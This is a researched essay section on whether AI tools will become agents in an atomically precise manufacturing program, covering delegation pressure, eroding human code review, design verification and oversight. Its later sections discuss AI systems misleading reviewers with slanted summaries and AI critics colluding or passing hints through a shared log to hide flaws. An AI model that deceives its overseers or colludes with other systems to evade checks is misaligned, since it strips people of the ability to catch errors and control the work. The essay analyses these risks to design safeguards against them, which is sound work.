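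Gwern also doubts that people will stay useful for checking an AI's work. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

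In APM, how much human approval slows the work depends on how often people step in. The Oak Ridge microscope made about 900 attempts to move molecules in 25 hours. If an operator had spent a minute approving each attempt, the run would have taken 40 hours, but reviewing the plan for an hour beforehand would have added only 4 percent. When a round of experiments takes six weeks because researchers have to order genes and grow proteins, a day-long meeting adds about 2 percent. But if a molecular printer could test a design in an hour, waiting a day for approval of each test would make the work take 25 times as long. The fast experiments Drexler hopes for would therefore strengthen Gwern's argument.

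Second, Gwern claims that agency makes an AI more intelligent, because choosing what to study and how to compute is a kind of action. A system can learn more from less data if it picks the most informative examples, spends extra computing time on hard questions and decides which experiment to run next.

Suppose a laboratory has 16 candidate tools and time for 192 trials. A fixed plan gives each tool 12 trials. An adaptive plan runs four rounds of 48 trials and drops the worse half of the tools after each round, so each remaining tool gets 3, 6, 12 and then 24 trials. The two finalists get 45 trials each, nearly four times as many as under the fixed plan, for the same total number of trials. However, the adaptive plan risks dropping the best tool early through bad luck.

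Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. The agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, and it can do better wherever actions help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also compares only performance, not the harm an agent might do with options that a tool lacks.

### Can services match them?

Rohin Shah replied that Drexler's model already includes services that improve the thinking of other services. A collection of such services could keep getting better without becoming the all-purpose agent that Drexler argues against. In the 16-tool example, people could set the rule for dropping tools and the number of trials, and a bounded service could do the rest. Shah still sided with Gwern overall, because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services.

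The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks tools and agents will specialise rather than compete. He said that developers of a model such as GPT-3.5 spent 99.9 percent of the computing power on training it to predict text. He compared the result to a forklift that does the heavy lifting of intelligence, and said developers then add a light adapter to make it a useful chatbot. He accepts that people will build agents and find them useful, and does not claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits.

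Barak's figure describes an old model. Reinforcement learning has since driven gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If Barak is right that agency is a thin layer on top of a large predictor, then turning a predictor into an agent takes little extra work, and the effort would do little to discourage people from making agents.

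*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. It adds that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, even if engineers want a docile tool. An APM program that buys a general model may therefore have to restrain agentic behavior that the supplier's training encouraged.

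Even good advice could push a program towards using an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool AI for the best plan that uses only the resources its controller already has. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most capable of them, so the best plan could be to let it act. Managers could rule out such plans in their request, but they would then know roughly how much the restriction was slowing the work.

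### The cost of watching

The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts much of Drexler's model but expects people to move away from it because supervision takes so much effort. The blogger imagines founding a pizza company. With a few hundred employees, the owner can still control every policy, though this takes most of the working day. With thousands, the owner has to delegate, and wants staff who can balance taste against health without detailed instructions. The owner might still cap spending on long-term development at a few percent. An owner who wants an even bigger business stops managing and invests in many companies, rewarding those that promise the most profit and paying little attention to how much they spend on research.

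Delegation never looks reckless in this story, yet by the end the owner has dropped the limits that Drexler wants on AI services. An APM manager could do the same. If each decision about an experiment takes half an hour, a manager can make 80 in a 40-hour week. If automation then makes the laboratory ten times faster, the manager has 800 decisions to make each week and three minutes for each. The laboratory then has to choose between hiring more managers, approving larger batches and letting an AI decide.

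Bayesian Investor thinks software can sometimes act fast enough without being an agent with broad goals. Trading software has to react faster than people can, but its owners can finish training it and make the strategic decisions before they switch it on, and a separate process can improve it later. The blogger also disputes Richard Ngo's claim that systems people can understand will be very uncompetitive, since such systems are sometimes easier to debug and build on. Even so, the blogger treats AI services as a stopgap. If the leading developers are fairly responsible, the blogger expects human-level services to arrive between a few months and ten years before human-level AI with broad goals of its own.

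### Which decisions would people keep?

Drexler expects people to give up quick decisions but keep strategic ones. He says a strategy chosen slowly can still allow a fast response, as with US nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades but which provides for swift retaliation. In a rare emergency, a leader could quickly choose by instinct from a menu of excellent options. He argues that as AI takes over higher-level decisions, the risks grow and the benefits shrink, so senior people will want to keep their authority.

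The size of that benefit depends on how fast the rest of the program is. Suppose an APM program needs ten strategic decisions, each delaying the work by a week, and AI has removed every other delay in funding and coordination. In the earlier ten-year example with fast design but ordinary laboratory work, those ten weeks make the program about 4 percent longer. If laboratory work also becomes ten times faster, they make it 39 percent longer. A manager can easily defend a 4 percent delay to investors, but a 39 percent delay might be enough to lose a race.

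Drexler allows that people could lose control against their will if someone more powerful forces them out. A board that thinks a rival is ahead could do this by replacing a cautious manager with one who approves whatever the AI proposes.

His other argument is that services are worth more because people can check them. Engineers can test a component separately and reuse it once it has proved reliable. They can also ask for competing designs, send them to independent reviewers and have a hostile team look for faults. All of this requires truly independent systems. Customers buying a machine with millions of moving parts are paying largely for reliability, so the ability to check services is a good reason to keep the work divided, but it is a weaker reason to keep people in charge, because AI managers could use the same checks.

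Drexler also argues that oversight need not slow research down. Taking part in the research itself may cause delays, but people can also guide it by setting objectives and assessing results, and monitor it for signs of danger. Neither has to delay the next experiment. He makes this argument only for basic AI technology, such as algorithms and training methods, which need not affect the world directly. He excludes the many real-world applications that he says will need repeated rounds of development with extensive human involvement.

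Developing APM means running laboratories, handling reactive materials and eventually making products. That makes it an application in the world, which the argument about fast oversight does not cover. A few parts of the program, such as generating and simulating molecular arms, resemble basic research, and people could reasonably let those run at full speed. Once the program starts to build things, Drexler's account implies that human involvement will take time, so the case for involving people has to rest on the value of better decisions.

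### How long can AI work alone?

Managers can delegate to AI only work that it can finish. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, mostly in software, that have checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. Horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

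The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but plausible errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62.

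Task difficulty for AI also rises unevenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and half-hour tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Real work also seems harder for AI models than benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) looks at the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time, and compares forecasts with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

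A horizon of 27 hours is a reason to delegate work to agents, but also to check it. If an agent has to complete ten tasks of that length in a row and succeeds at each half the time, all ten will succeed about once in 1,000 tries. If someone checks each result and orders a repeat when it fails, the agent needs about 20 attempts in total on average. Software can check the results when success is easy to measure. When success is hard to measure, a person still has to judge the results, and AI is also weaker at those tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful.

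These results show that AI can now carry out long pieces of digital work, so an APM program could probably soon delegate days of simulation and data analysis at a time. They provide little evidence about how long an AI could run a chemistry laboratory, because the benchmark tasks don't include equipment failures such as a leaking pump, and laboratory setbacks can take much longer to recover from. A decomposed sample may set a chemist back a month, whereas a software agent can rerun a failed test in seconds and start again from a saved copy.

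### When reviewers cannot keep up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to human review at a mid-sized software firm as AI produced more of the work. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests merged into the company's code.

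The company reached its target in the tenth month. He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI, and cannot tell how much of the remaining gain also came from it. By the end, AI had written about 90 percent of the changes. The number of changes had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check.

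| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Together, the figures imply that about nine times as many changes went through without human review as before. People wrote more comments in total, but the volume of code grew faster. Most of their extra reviews were approvals without comment.

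The obvious measures of quality did not get worse. The company did not undo a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss security incidents, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limit on spending on AI tools.

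Human review at the company shrank without a collapse in quality or any general decision that people should stop reviewing, which is important for the question of human direction. The company's official measure of success counted merged changes, so it did not record the decline in scrutiny. Moving routine checks to machines may still have done no harm.

Human review is easier to justify in molecular engineering than in software. New code takes so little effort to run that an hour of review is a large part of the total work. If testing a molecular design takes six weeks, an hour spent looking for mistakes adds little and could prevent a wasted experiment. Undoing a code change is also much easier than making up six weeks of lost laboratory work. This incentive to review would weaken as experiments got faster, at the same time as the pressure to delegate increased.

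### Directing designs that nobody can follow

People may also approve designs because they cannot find anything to object to, and they check less as their trust grows. An arm with millions of atoms is too complicated to check atom by atom, and an AI might choose its shape for reasons it cannot explain simply. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary may leave out a serious drawback or present it in the most attractive light.

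People normally direct engineering work without following every detail. An airline, for example, can choose an aircraft without understanding each turbine blade. People still direct the work if they set the requirements, can tell when a design fails to meet them, and are in a position to reject it. The airline relies on independent inspectors and on tests of the actual engine, and an APM program would need equivalents of both.

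Managers could test how well they catch serious flaws in the plans they review. Suppose independent engineers plant such flaws in 20 plans and mix them with the real ones. If the managers catch 18, their review is useful, but if they catch only two, the program is already relying on the AI's judgement, even if its rules require human control.

Physical tests provide evidence that does not depend on anyone's explanation. A program could test a single arm first, then an arm with its tool attached, then a small sealed array, and later a larger system. People would set the pass mark for each stage before seeing the results, and nothing would move to the next stage without their approval.

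Such tests become much more powerful as the machines improve. To show with 95 percent confidence that an arm misses less than once in 100 million placements, engineers would need about 300 million placements without a miss. That would take 570 years at a laboratory microscope's rate of one placement a minute, but only five minutes at the million placements a second that Drexler expects, provided that an instrument could detect every miss. Testing his stricter limit of one error in 10¹⁵ to the same confidence at that speed would take one device 95 years, though a million devices could do it in 50 minutes.

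The first machines would therefore be the hardest to verify, and people would have to rely more on simulations and AI critics to check them. Tests also cover only the conditions that engineers think to try. An arm could pass every test in a vacuum but jam when a trace of water gets in. A device could also have an unwanted function that no test triggers. Asking for the simplest design that meets the specification would reduce this risk, and separate AI critics could suggest conditions that the designers had overlooked.

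### Could the critics collude?

A common worry is that highly capable AI systems, asked to check one another's work, would cooperate to hide flaws and deceive people. Drexler argues that such collusion is fragile, and lists conditions that make it easier or harder. The last column of the table below applies these conditions to an APM program that uses current general models.

| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | In an APM program |
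|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | There are few | There are many | Many copies of a few models |
| Honest reports | It can succeed despite a few | A single one exposes it | Depends on whether people act on a lone warning |
| Similarity | Systems share histories and aims | Their histories differ and their aims conflict | Different roles, often the same training |
| Repetition | They meet often and see each other's actions | Each decides once, mostly unobserved | Fresh starts, but a shared project log |
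| Common knowledge | All know the arrangement | Most know little about it | Models may have read about such arrangements |

Drexler argues that good engineering produces the safer conditions anyway. A program gets better answers if it uses several different systems to propose designs, rewards critics for finding faults, and gives each system only the information its task requires. He agrees with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that arguments for robust collusion rest on many unstated assumptions. If each of five critics independently had a 50 percent chance of joining a deception, all five would join only about 3 percent of the time.

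The argument is weakest where it assumes the systems are independent. Programs have a strong financial reason to use one general model in many roles, and copies of a model that would deceive people in one role may well do so in the others. The copies don't need to exchange secret messages if their training leads them all to the same choice. A project log that carries lessons from one task to the next could also carry hints between copies. Drexler's answer to the worst case is that a superintelligence would infer that differently designed systems were checking it, but this works only if somebody has built and deployed those systems.

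A program could buy critic models from rival developers, hide which model wrote each design, and restrict what AI systems can write in the log. These measures would help, although models from different companies may still have learned from much of the same text.

Honest critics cause a problem too, because they raise false alarms. If each critic wrongly objects to 5 percent of sound designs, five independent critics will raise at least one objection to 23 percent of them, and 20 critics to 64 percent. Managers in a hurry would soon ignore lone warnings, and then a single honest critic could no longer expose collusion among the others. Drexler's argument holds up fairly well as a guide to design, but following it protects a program only if people pay for critics that really differ and have time to investigate when one disagrees with the rest.

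### When the people in charge want harm

All these safeguards depend on the people directing the program having acceptable aims. Drexler acknowledges that their aims may be unacceptable, and that advanced AI services could help them do harm in ways nobody has yet imagined. He also expects AI to help with detection and defence. He calls for research on new policies but does not propose any in detail.

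Bounded tools do not reduce this risk, and in some ways they make it worse. A service that works as intended will design whatever is specified, whether the finished machine will make medicines or weapons. Dividing the work can also hide its purpose. A service given only a motor's dimensions and load cannot tell what the motor will drive, so it has no reason to refuse. A system with broader knowledge might recognise a dangerous project, but giving every service that knowledge would undo part of the separation meant to make the program safe.

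Human approval does not prevent harm when the person approving the plan intends it. AI critics could warn that a product would be dangerous, but if their reports go only to the managers, the managers can ignore them or switch the critics off. Someone outside the program, such as a regulator or an independent inspector, would need access to the plans and the laboratory, and the authority to stop the work.
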